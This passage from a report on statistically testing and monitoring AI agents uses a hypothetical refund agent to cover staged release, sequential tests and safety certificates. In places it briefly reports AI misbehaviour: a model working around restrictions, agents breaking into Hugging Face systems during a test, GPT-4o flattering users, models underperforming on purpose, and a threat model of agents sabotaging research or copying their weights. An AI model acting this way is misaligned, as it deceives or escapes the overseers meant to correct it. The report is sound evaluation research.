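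A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When failures are concentrated in tasks the agent can't do at all, making a task longer adds less risk than a constant hazard would suggest.

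Both sets of figures measure failure to finish a task, which may follow a different pattern from misbehaviour. But they show that assuming a constant hazard can overestimate or underestimate later failures.

### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make more consistent or more random mistakes as they reason for longer. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

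error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

If a test scores a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and a model fails a prompt with probability p, then the average squared error is p, bias² is p², and variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence, which is variance divided by average squared error, is therefore 1 − p. It is about 0.5 for a prompt that triggers Fault B and almost 1 for Fault A.

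The team ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or actions. Since harder questions also take longer, the team compared long and short answers to the same question. Errors in the longer half were more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

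This means one run of a long task is a poor guide to the next run of it. Repeating a prompt also becomes more useful. When failures are rare, the correlation ρ between runs of one prompt is roughly 1 minus the error-incoherence. If error-incoherence rose from 0.5 to 0.9, ten runs of each of 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent trials instead of 1,800.

Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while the number of failures falls, and it can't be converted into a hazard. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. OpenAI's long-running model is some evidence against relying on this conclusion, because it persistently worked around obstacles to finish its task. The paper allows for such cases. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the team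 worries that bias would dominate in capable models whose developers specified the training goal badly.

### How few long tests exist

METR rates its tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In January 2026, it expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports that only five took 16 hours or more. METR (2026) confirmed in March that none took more than 30 hours.

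METR runs an agent six times on each task, within a limit on time and tokens, so the five longest tasks get 30 runs in total. If an agent did nothing harmful in any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10%, assuming the runs are independent. If all six runs of a task always had the same outcome, the 30 runs would count as only five independent trials, and the bound would be 45%. METR designed the suite to measure ability rather than safety, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

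Hours of human work are also an imperfect measure of session length. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A tester interested in Fault C would want to know how many steps the agent took.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented newer METR measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. One new task asked AI models to design evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Writing good long tests therefore probably still requires a lot of human work. The refund company's tests are easier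 to write than METR's because they require long conversations about refunds, which an AI model playing the customer can produce, rather than new problems that take an expert several days.

### What can change after the test

Some failures appear late because something changed after the test. The change may be in the system itself, its users, or its setting (its instructions, its tools and the software that runs it).

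The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were in the software used to run the model. Anthropic introduced the routing bug on 5 August and the other two in software updates on 25 and 26 August. One update sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in a reply to an English question. In the other, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause of an old rounding problem and removed a temporary workaround for it, but the workaround had also been hiding a more serious bug in the code that picks the most likely next tokens.

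Exposure to the routing bug depended on where a customer bought access. The bug initially misrouted 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A test of 10,000 requests would have included about 80 misrouted ones at the initial rate, about 18 at the peak rate on Amazon's service, and most likely none on Google's. Even a test that included misrouted requests could have missed the problem, as Anthropic's own evaluations did, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

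A second episode, in March and April 2026, shows that time can matter as well as the number of steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to its programming agent that was meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept doing so at every later turn, and Claude increasingly forgot why it was doing what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A test session without an hour's break cannot trigger this fault, even if it runs for a thousand steps. A tester could cover such faults by adding real pauses or by moving the test system's clock forward between messages.

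In the same period, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After the release, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. The engineers withdrew the instruction four days after it went live.

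The way people use an agent can change just as quickly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. Its researchers are not typical customers, and more use may mean more sessions rather than longer ones. But if the share of refund sessions that pass step 200 rose from 2% to 6%, Fault C would cause 600 bad refunds a month instead of 200, with no change to the agent.

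### Systems that learn in use

Most current models don't learn from their users. A developer trains the model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, so the test result applies to the weights in use until the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what would happen if a model kept adjusting its weights during use, which researchers call continual learning.

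Its main example is a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests. After release, users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that giving in satisfies users, so it refuses less over thousands of conversations, even though no one has attacked it. It could also lose its safety training as it learns new things, because both are stored in the same weights.

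This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the article says that leading models do not yet learn continually at scale. If they did, their failure rates could rise after release. Suppose the refund agent began with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 and the rate doubled every month. It would pass the ceiling of 1 in 3,339 during the third month, even though the ceiling was correct when the company calculated it.

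The article distinguishes changes to a system's weights from memory, in which the system saves notes or looks up documents while its weights stay fixed. Developers can delete a harmful note, but they have no reliable way to remove a harmful habit from the weights. Memory can still undermine a test result. If an agent wrongly notes that regular customers may return goods late, it may apply that rule in every later session. Tests that start with an empty memory only show how the agent behaves when it is new. To test later behavior, a tester would run long series of sessions, carrying the memory from each session to the next, and count each series as one trial.

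For systems that do learn, the article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and evaluating it again once it passes that limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult, since a small change to a model's weights might weaken its refusals. The article also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, but says the tools for this don't exist yet.

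If a company tests a learning system often, the system may learn from the tests and become better at passing them. Testing a copy and discarding it would avoid this, but the result would apply only to the system as it was when the company copied it.

### Which results survive a change

These changes affect different parts of the stratified-test formula for the live failure rate, W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ and so on. Some alter only the shares W, some alter the failure rates p for particular conversations, and some could alter every p.

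| Change | What the old test still supports | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of conversation become more or less common | The failure rate for each kind | Nothing new: recalculate with the new shares |
| A new kind of conversation, with a tool available only there | The rates for all other kinds | The new kind |
| New serving software that should not affect replies | Everything, if the replies really are unaffected | The same inputs on the old and new software |
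| A new line in the general instructions | Nothing, until new tests support it | The full range of conversations |
| A new model, or new weights | Nothing, until new tests support it | The full range of conversations |

Testing only the difference can save a lot of work. Suppose the company has 10,000 clean tests drawn from live traffic, and then begins to handle flight refunds, which make up 5% of conversations and use a separate tool. It runs 1,000 tests on flight refunds and none fails. To be 95% confident in both results together, it calculates each bound at 97.5% confidence, which gives 3.69/10,000 for the old conversations and 3.69/1,000 for the new ones. The bound on the overall rate is

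0.95 × 0.000369 + 0.05 × 0.00369 = 0.00054,

or about 1 in 1,900. The company has kept the value of its original test and run only a tenth as many new conversations.

This works only if the change cannot affect the other 95% of conversations. Ordinary code can guarantee that, for example by making the flight tool unavailable in them. An instruction to the model can affect every conversation, even if it mentions only flights, because it is part of the model's input in all of them. Anthropic's word limits were about length, but they also made the agent worse at programming.

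When the serving software changes, a tester can run a more sensitive check by giving the old and new versions the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each token. This needs no judge, and it can reveal a difference long before that difference causes a bad refund. The comparison has to include the final choice of words, because one of the 2025 bugs arose after the model had computed its scores. It also has to run under live conditions, because that bug's effects depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and even whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

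To know which row of the table applies, the tester needs a record of exactly what the company tested: the weights, instructions, tools, settings, serving software and contents of memory. Any difference between that record and the system in live use is a change to classify. A company that rents its model can't complete the record, because the provider controls the weights and serving software. The company can ask for notice of changes, but the provider can only report the ones it knows matter. For example, Anthropic introduced the routing bug on 5 August 2025 but did not open an investigation until late that month.

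## Testing in stages and after release

A company that can't see every change to its system can still look for the effects by rerunning the same test. Suppose the refund company reruns its 10,000 test conversations once a month for a year, with the same customer messages each time. After twelve runs, the chance of having seen Fault A at least once is 99.8%, up from 39% after one. The chance for Fault B rises only from 5% to just under 10%, which is the chance that the test conversations contain its trigger at all, and Fault C stays hidden.

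Repeating a test makes its result less noisy but doesn't cover any new conditions. It can also show that something has changed. If the messages stay the same and the failure rate moves by more than chance would explain, the system or the judge is different. Detecting such a change takes many trials when failures are rare. If an update doubled a failure rate from 1 in 800 to 1 in 400, the company would need about 19,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

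### How much drift a rerun can detect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an October preprint, treats a repeated test like a laboratory scale, which needs to be checked for consistent readings and against known weights. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One of Kaplan's tests has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether a model declines resources and access that its task doesn't require.

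Kaplan put every question to the same model twice to see how much the scores varied. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point fall after an update may not reflect a real change. Most of this variation came from randomness in the model's answers and little came from the AI judge, so adding questions reduces it more than improving the judge does.

In an experiment with known weights, two small open models were trained on 6,000 medical questions with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in a model that started near 95% good answers, and 6.5 to 11 points in models that started lower. Halving that shift takes four times as many questions. The required sample also grows quickly when failure rates are below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent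 replies from each version.

Kaplan's most useful result for testers is that the measured effect of harmful training can depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. After training on data that was 75% harmful, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave 30.4 points fewer good answers with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the same weights gave only 1.2 points fewer, which is within the noise. A company that reran its test only with reasoning on would miss the drop.

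A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall score barely changed while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Both models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kaplan changed them on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause drift. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers drifted no less on questions that looked more like tests, but this doesn't show that the questions would catch a model that deliberately hides a change.

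### One per cent of traffic for a month

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small share of users first and widens access as evidence accumulates. Suppose the refund company sends a random 1% of its customers to the agent for a month, while human staff serve the rest. The agent handles 10,000 conversations, exactly as many as in the pre-release test. These are the chances of seeing each fault at least once:

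| Fault | Expected failures in the month | Pre-release test | 1% release, all failures noticed | 1% release, half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intermittent | 0.5 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| B, condition-dependent | 10 | 5% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| C, delayed | 2 | 0 | 86% | 63% |

Live use doesn't make Fault A easier to detect, since detection depends only on the number of conversations. The other two faults become visible because live customers use gift cards and foreign currencies, and nobody cuts their sessions off at step 50.

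The last column is for a monitor, whether a person or an AI judge, that misses failures at random. Random misses matter little when ten failures are expected. But a monitor that reads only the first 50 steps of each session would record none of Fault C's failures, even after full release.

The choice of customers matters as much as their number. Volunteers may be unusually patient or curious, and a single small national site might handle no foreign currencies. Returning customers should get the same agent each time so that long histories can build up. A month also covers only one season, and failure rates can vary widely within a single deployment.

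A stage with no failures also limits how many failures to expect in the next one. After n conversations without a failure, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3/n, so if the next stage is g times as large, the company should expect at most 3g failures. Going from 1% to 10% of traffic risks up to about 30 bad refunds, while going straight from 1% to everyone risks up to about 300. This is a good reason to widen access in several steps, though the calculation assumes that later customers resemble earlier ones.

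### The error in checking every day

Checking the results before the end of the month, as companies do, raises the chance of approving an agent that fails too often. Suppose the company wants a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound every evening and will open the agent to everyone on the first evening that the bound is below that limit. With 333 conversations a day, that happens if there are no failures by day 9, at most one by day 15, two by day 19, three by day 24 or four by day 28. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 should pass 5% of the time, but with these five chances it passes about 11% of the time.

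Medical researchers have long known about this. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a test with a 5% error rate would find a difference between two equally good treatments if researchers repeated it as patients accumulated:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
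| No limit | 100% |

His remedy was to use a stricter test at each look. With ten looks, each should use a significance level of about 1% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Researchers have to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward for a service that runs indefinitely.

Repeated checking also makes false findings more likely in language-model rankings. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly declared a difference in 30 to 51% of runs. A method designed for repeated checking did so in 1.6%.

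### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s, for inspecting factory goods, that allows a look after every item. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, then keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀).
- After a clean conversation, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative.

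The company halts the release if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and widens the release if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). α is the tolerated chance of halting the release of an agent whose rate is p₀, and β is the tolerated chance of widening the release of an agent whose rate is p₁.

If p₀ is 1 in 10,000, p₁ is 1 in 1,000, and both error rates are 5%, each failure adds 2.30 to the running total, each clean conversation subtracts 0.0009, and the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. With no failures, the agent passes after about 3,270 conversations, not many more than the 2,995 needed for a single look. Two failures within about the first 1,850 conversations halt it.

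The invented agent fails once in 800 live conversations. Wald's test would need about 1,900 conversations on average to pass or fail it, which would take less than six days at 1% of traffic. The agent would give two or three bad refunds in that time, compared with 12 or 13 in a full month at the same traffic level. The test has about a 2% chance of passing the agent by mistake.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a version of the test for medical outcomes that also adjusts for how ill each patient was. One of the strengths it lists is that the method already accounts for re-analysis after every case. The main drawback is that the test compares only two rates. If the true rate lies between them, the test may take a long time and could give either result.

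### Bounds that stay valid however often one looks

A company may prefer a bound on the failure rate to a verdict. An ordinary 95% bound U is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. An always-valid bound satisfies a stronger condition:

P(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 95%.

The company can check the results after each conversation and stop whenever it likes, and the chance that the bound was ever wrong is still at most 5%.

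One such bound follows from a variation on Wald's test. To test a limit L, start with a score of 1. Multiply it by (1 − L/10)/(1 − L) after each clean conversation and by 1/10 after each failure. If the true failure rate is L, the average multiplier is

(1 − L) × (1 − L/10)/(1 − L) + L × 1/10 = 1,

and for higher failure rates it is below 1. The score therefore doesn't grow on average unless the true rate is below L. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) applies to the continuous monitoring of automated decisions, then limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the company can rule out L. After n conversations with k failures, the lowest limit that it can rule out is approximately

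Uₙ = (3.33 + 2.56k)/n.

With no failures in 10,000 conversations, this bound is 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 3,339 for the ordinary bound. With three failures, it is about 1 in 910 instead of 1 in 1,290. Being able to check the results any number of times therefore loosens the bound only slightly when failures are very few, but more as they increase. However large n gets, this bound stays at least about 2.6 times the true rate.

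Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that limits taken directly from Wald's test don't shrink to the true value, and they construct limits that do. One of these stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary confidence interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000.

Some of the simplest published formulas give loose limits on rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks at the results. The nth look gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), so the total over an endless series is δ. The margin at look n is then √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). After 10,000 clean trials, that is 3.4 percentage points, so the ceiling on the failure rate is about 1 in 30. A formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1 in 56. Both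 ceilings are valid, but they are loose because the formulas allow for as much random variation as a coin toss has, and rare failures vary far less. A tester who needs a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 should use a bound designed for low rates.

### Detecting that the rate has changed

All of these bounds pool the whole record, so once the agent has been in use for some time, a recent change has little effect on them. If it gives 100 bad refunds a month for a year and then 200 in the thirteenth month, the monthly average rises only to about 108. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should check whether a system's behaviour has changed as well as whether its answers are good, and proposes alarms from industrial quality control.

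The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is one of these. It uses the same steps as Wald's test but never lets the score fall below zero, so a long good record can't build up credit that would hide a later deterioration. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, write it as

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where Wₜ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a failure and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a success. An alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h.

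Suppose the company repairs its agent, and the usual rate at full traffic is now 1 bad refund in 10,000 conversations, or 100 a month. It wants to know if that rate doubles. Each failure adds 0.69 to the score, and 10,000 clean conversations subtract 1. At the usual rate the score keeps sinking back to zero, but at twice that rate it climbs by about 0.39 per 10,000 conversations. The choice of h is a trade between false alarms and delay:

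| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles | Bad refunds during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1 month | 2.0 days | 13 |
| 5.7 | 1 year | 3.8 days | 26 |
| 8.0 | 10 years | 5.6 days | 38 |

Cutting false alarms from monthly to yearly adds less than two days to the detection delay. The chart detects bigger changes much sooner. If an update brought Fault B back, adding 1,000 bad refunds a month, the chart with h = 5.7 would raise the alarm in about seven hours.

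If the monitor detects only half of the failures, and the limit is reset to give one false alarm a year, the average delay between a doubling of the failure rate and the alarm grows from 3.8 days to 6.6. The agent gives about 44 bad refunds in those 6.6 days.

The chart takes 128,000 conversations to detect the doubling, though, which is 3.8 days at full traffic but would be more than a year at 1% of traffic. Hubig and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations of German hospitals. For the smallest hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, the charts usually raised no alarm within the year even when care had got worse.

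A chart with a fixed baseline will also trigger an alarm every January if the weeks after Christmas bring more difficult refunds. Hospitals deal with this by estimating each patient's risk, so that a death in a high-risk operation raises the score less than a death in a routine one. The refund company could use the failure rates from its stratified test as the expected risk for each type of refund.

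### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and describes the results of each test in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

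The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Real users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

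The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Engineers changed the model's general instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

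OpenAI ran a small trial before full release, but it missed the fault. The trial recorded signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and a model that flatters people is likely to get more of those. OpenAI also suspects that a new training signal based on the same kind of rating was partly responsible for the flattery. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The refund company would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, because customers like getting refunds even when the rules forbid them.

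OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. It also says its evaluations won't catch everything.

### How drug surveillance compares

Medicine has gathered evidence in stages for decades. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep monitoring products after approving them. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* distinguishes passive systems, which rely on people to report problems, from active ones, which search medical records. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration since 1990 between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organizations, is an active system. Since 2005 it has analysed new records in close to real time.

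*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, written by people who built that system, explains that they chose Wald's test because they planned to examine the data every week. They first tried it on vaccines with known risks, much as Kaplan tried his questions on models with known damage. They were puzzled when an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which was supposed to be gentler. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

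An AI company can make the same mistake. If it replaces a monitor that catches half of the failures with one that catches all of them, the recorded failure rate doubles even though the agent hasn't changed. Regrading old transcripts with a new judge also causes problems because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, most sequential methods assume that the data behind earlier looks will not change.

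These methods have a fair record on known problems. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial by Brown and colleagues on six years of records covering about eight million insured people. A variant of Wald's test that doesn't need one fixed value for the unacceptable rate detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two harmless drugs used as controls. Researchers have used the same variant for COVID-19 vaccines in Korea, comparing illness rates after vaccination with background rates every month (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*). During its 1% stage, the refund company can get its background rate from the human staff who serve the other 99%.

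AI developers have two advantages over drug regulators. A company can read every conversation its agent has, and can restore an old version in about a day, whereas pills already sold are in people's homes. In other respects drug regulators have the easier task. A pill keeps its formula for years, so evidence about it accumulates, while a model may change every few weeks. Hospitals also record a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects the drug. If a chatbot's advice harms someone a month later, the transcript may not show it.

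### Objections to learning from live use

Staged release uses people to find faults, and those people may never have agreed to it. The refund agent is an easy case because its errors cost the company money, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice to someone in distress harms the user. Making the stage small and stopping early reduces the number of failures, from 1,250 in a full month to two or three in the example with Wald's test, but doesn't protect the people affected by the failures that remain.

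A better answer is to observe the system's decisions before they can do harm. During the 1% stage, staff could approve each refund before any money moved, so the company would learn about bad decisions without losing money on them. This works for actions that can wait, but it is much harder for conversation, where the reply itself may do the harm. Asking for volunteers settles the question of consent but makes the sample less typical.

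Some harms can't be undone, and a staged release offers little protection against them. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A stage of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of revealing this, so the company would almost certainly go on to full release, where it should expect 1.2 catastrophes a year. It would probably learn of the fault only when a catastrophe happened. Developers have to prevent failures like this beforehand, for example by not giving the agent the power to cause them. Staging also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the system, which isn't possible once other people have copies of its weights.

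Monitors miss problems they weren't built to detect, as OpenAI's user trial did. Adding sources of evidence helps if they don't all miss the same problems. The refund company could combine its AI judge with customer complaints, a monthly comparison with the accounts and a random sample of transcripts for staff to read without a checklist. Someone also needs the authority to act on a vague doubt. OpenAI's expert testers had such a doubt, but the company gave more weight to the numbers.

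METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, objects to the whole sequence of testing, release and monitoring because danger can start before the test. Thieves may steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, employees may secretly misuse a powerful model, and an AI agent working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test just before public release comes too late if any of these harms has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

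METR recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before wide internal use. It also asks them to protect the weights, monitor their own staff's use of the model and tell the public how they decide such matters. It still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outside users.

Much of this amounts to starting the stages earlier, with the company's own employees as the first small group of users. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, giving some staff monitored access and pausing that access after the model got around restrictions. Monitored staff access does not protect the model from theft. As METR notes, withdrawing a model from public use stops outsiders from misusing it through the service, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

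## What a safety certificate can state and when it lapses

After the tests, someone has to write down what they support. "The agent passed its safety evaluation" leaves out almost everything that a manager, customer or regulator would need to know before relying on it. A defensible certificate contains at least:

- the exact model weights, instructions, tools, settings and serving software, since a change to any of them can void the result
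- how the testers drew the test cases, and how long they let each one run
- what counts as a failure, and how many failures the judge misses
- the upper bound on the failure rate, with its confidence level
- the conditions that the tests left out or barely touched
- the assumptions behind the bound
- an expiry date, and the events that would end the certificate sooner

The record behind a certificate should also describe the test setup. A commentary in SC Media, an outlet for security professionals, urges buyers of AI evaluations to demand a dated record of every run that includes the version of the test environment, the network access that applied, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. The advice responds to the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached real systems. Irregular, a firm that runs such tests, traced the incidents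 its customers had publicly disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. A certificate can therefore lapse months after it is issued because the tester finds a defect while working for another customer. The commentary recommends contracts that require the tester to report such defects and determine which earlier runs they affected.

### A certificate for the refund agent

Suppose the company's original 10,000 conversations all came out clean. The company also planted 100 forbidden refunds in other transcripts, and the judge caught all of them. It could then issue this certificate:

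| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 1.0, with the weights, instructions, tools, settings and serving software in the build record of 1 March, and an empty memory. |
| Failure | A refund that breaks the company's refund rules of 1 March. |
| Tests | The company's test generator produced 10,000 conversations at random. The agent handled each one once, up to step 50. No failures occurred. |
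| Judge | An AI judge read every conversation. In a separate check, it caught 100 of 100 planted failures. |
| Result | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 2,500 conversations of this kind contain a failure in their first 50 steps. |
| Gaps | The company did not test later steps, saved memory or a busy server. Gift cards appeared in 0.1% of tests, against 4% of orders, and foreign currencies in 1%, against 5%. |
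| Assumptions | The conversations were independent, and the judge catches real failures as often as planted ones. Anyone who applies the result to customers also assumes that their conversations resemble the tests and that the agent behaves the same way outside a test. The company has not shown this. |
| Lapse | The certificate ends on 1 September. It ends sooner if the system or the refund rules change, if the company finds a defect in the judge or the test environment, or if the first 10,000 customer conversations produce ten or more forbidden refunds. |

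The limit of 1 in 2,500 is looser than the usual zero-failure bound of 1 in 3,339 because it also allows for errors by the judge. The company splits its 5% risk of error equally between two bounds, each at 97.5% confidence. The clean run shows that the judge would report at most 3.69 failures per 10,000, and the planted failures show that it catches at least 96.4% of failures like the planted ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.83 per 10,000, or about 1 in 2,610, which the company rounds to the more cautious 1 in 2,500.

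The tests behind this certificate missed all three faults, yet nothing in its wording is false:

| Fault | Why the tests missed it | Why the result is still true |
|---|---|---|
| A, intermittent | It strikes 1 conversation in 20,000 | That rate is well below the limit |
| B, condition-dependent | The trigger probably never came up | It adds only 1 failure per 200,000 conversations of this kind |
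| C, delayed | It cannot begin before step 200 | The claim stops at step 50 |

A manager who read only the result and applied it to live traffic would still badly underestimate the failure rate, because the agent fails in 1 of 800 customer conversations. If the company had written "fewer than 1 in 2,500 customer conversations", the certificate would have been false.

A careful reader could still get a useful warning from the certificate. Gift cards are 40 times as common in orders as in the tests, which is a good reason to ask for more tests with them. Those tests would soon expose Fault B. The reader should also ask about longer sessions, because the tests stop at step 50. Nothing points to Fault A, but the company accepted failures that rare when it settled for a limit of 1 in 2,500. However, the "Gaps" row can include only features somebody thought to count, so it would not mention gift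 cards if nobody had compared payment methods.

The ten-refund rule covers some of what the tests left out. If customers' conversations failed at a rate of exactly 1 in 2,500, the company would expect four bad refunds in the first 10,000 conversations, and the chance of ten or more would be below 1%. With the agent's real faults, that chance is about 80% if the company notices every failure.

A certificate based on a test that found failures can be more useful than this clean one. Suppose the company had drawn its 10,000 conversations from live traffic, let them run to their natural end and seen 12 failures. Leaving aside errors by the judge, it could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 customer conversations fail. That limit is five times looser, but the manager would use it to expect up to 2,000 bad refunds a month, which is the right order of magnitude.

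### How a safety case joins tests to other evidence

A certificate reports one kind of evidence. In a safety case, the developer breaks a claim about a particular use into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose the refund company plans to serve 1% of its customers with the agent for a month and wants to argue that the possible losses are acceptable. Based on the certificate, it might expect at most four forbidden refunds in 10,000 conversations. Ordinary code outside the model rejects any refund above $100, so the expected loss from those conversations is at most $400. The same code sends every customer to human staff once the agent has paid out $5,000 in a day, so the agent can't pay out more than $150,000 over 30 days, even if every refund is forbidden.

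The $400 figure assumes that customers' conversations resemble the test conversations, which they don't. With the agent's real faults, the expected loss could be as high as $1,250. The $150,000 ceiling doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, but it depends on the code working and on the agent having no other way to move money. Keeping the two arguments separate lets a reviewer see which conclusion fails if a piece of evidence is wrong. A company that could afford to lose $150,000 could deploy the agent without relying much on the test.

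Other safety cases rest on what a model cannot do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template, cited in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Such an argument needs evidence that the testers brought out the model's full ability. That evidence can be hard to get, as the UK's AI Security Institute showed when its blue team failed to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

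*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a related document called a Validity Case. Its writer must support the claim, limit what others rely on it for, and give them an effective way to challenge and correct it. The provider supplies evidence about the AI system's capabilities and known limitations, and the organisation that uses the system must justify applying that evidence to its own setting and decisions. According to the proposal, completing a documentation checklist can't provide that justification. In the refund example, the firm that trained the underlying model doesn't know how many customers pay with gift cards, but the refund company can easily find out.

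### Declaring and justifying assumptions

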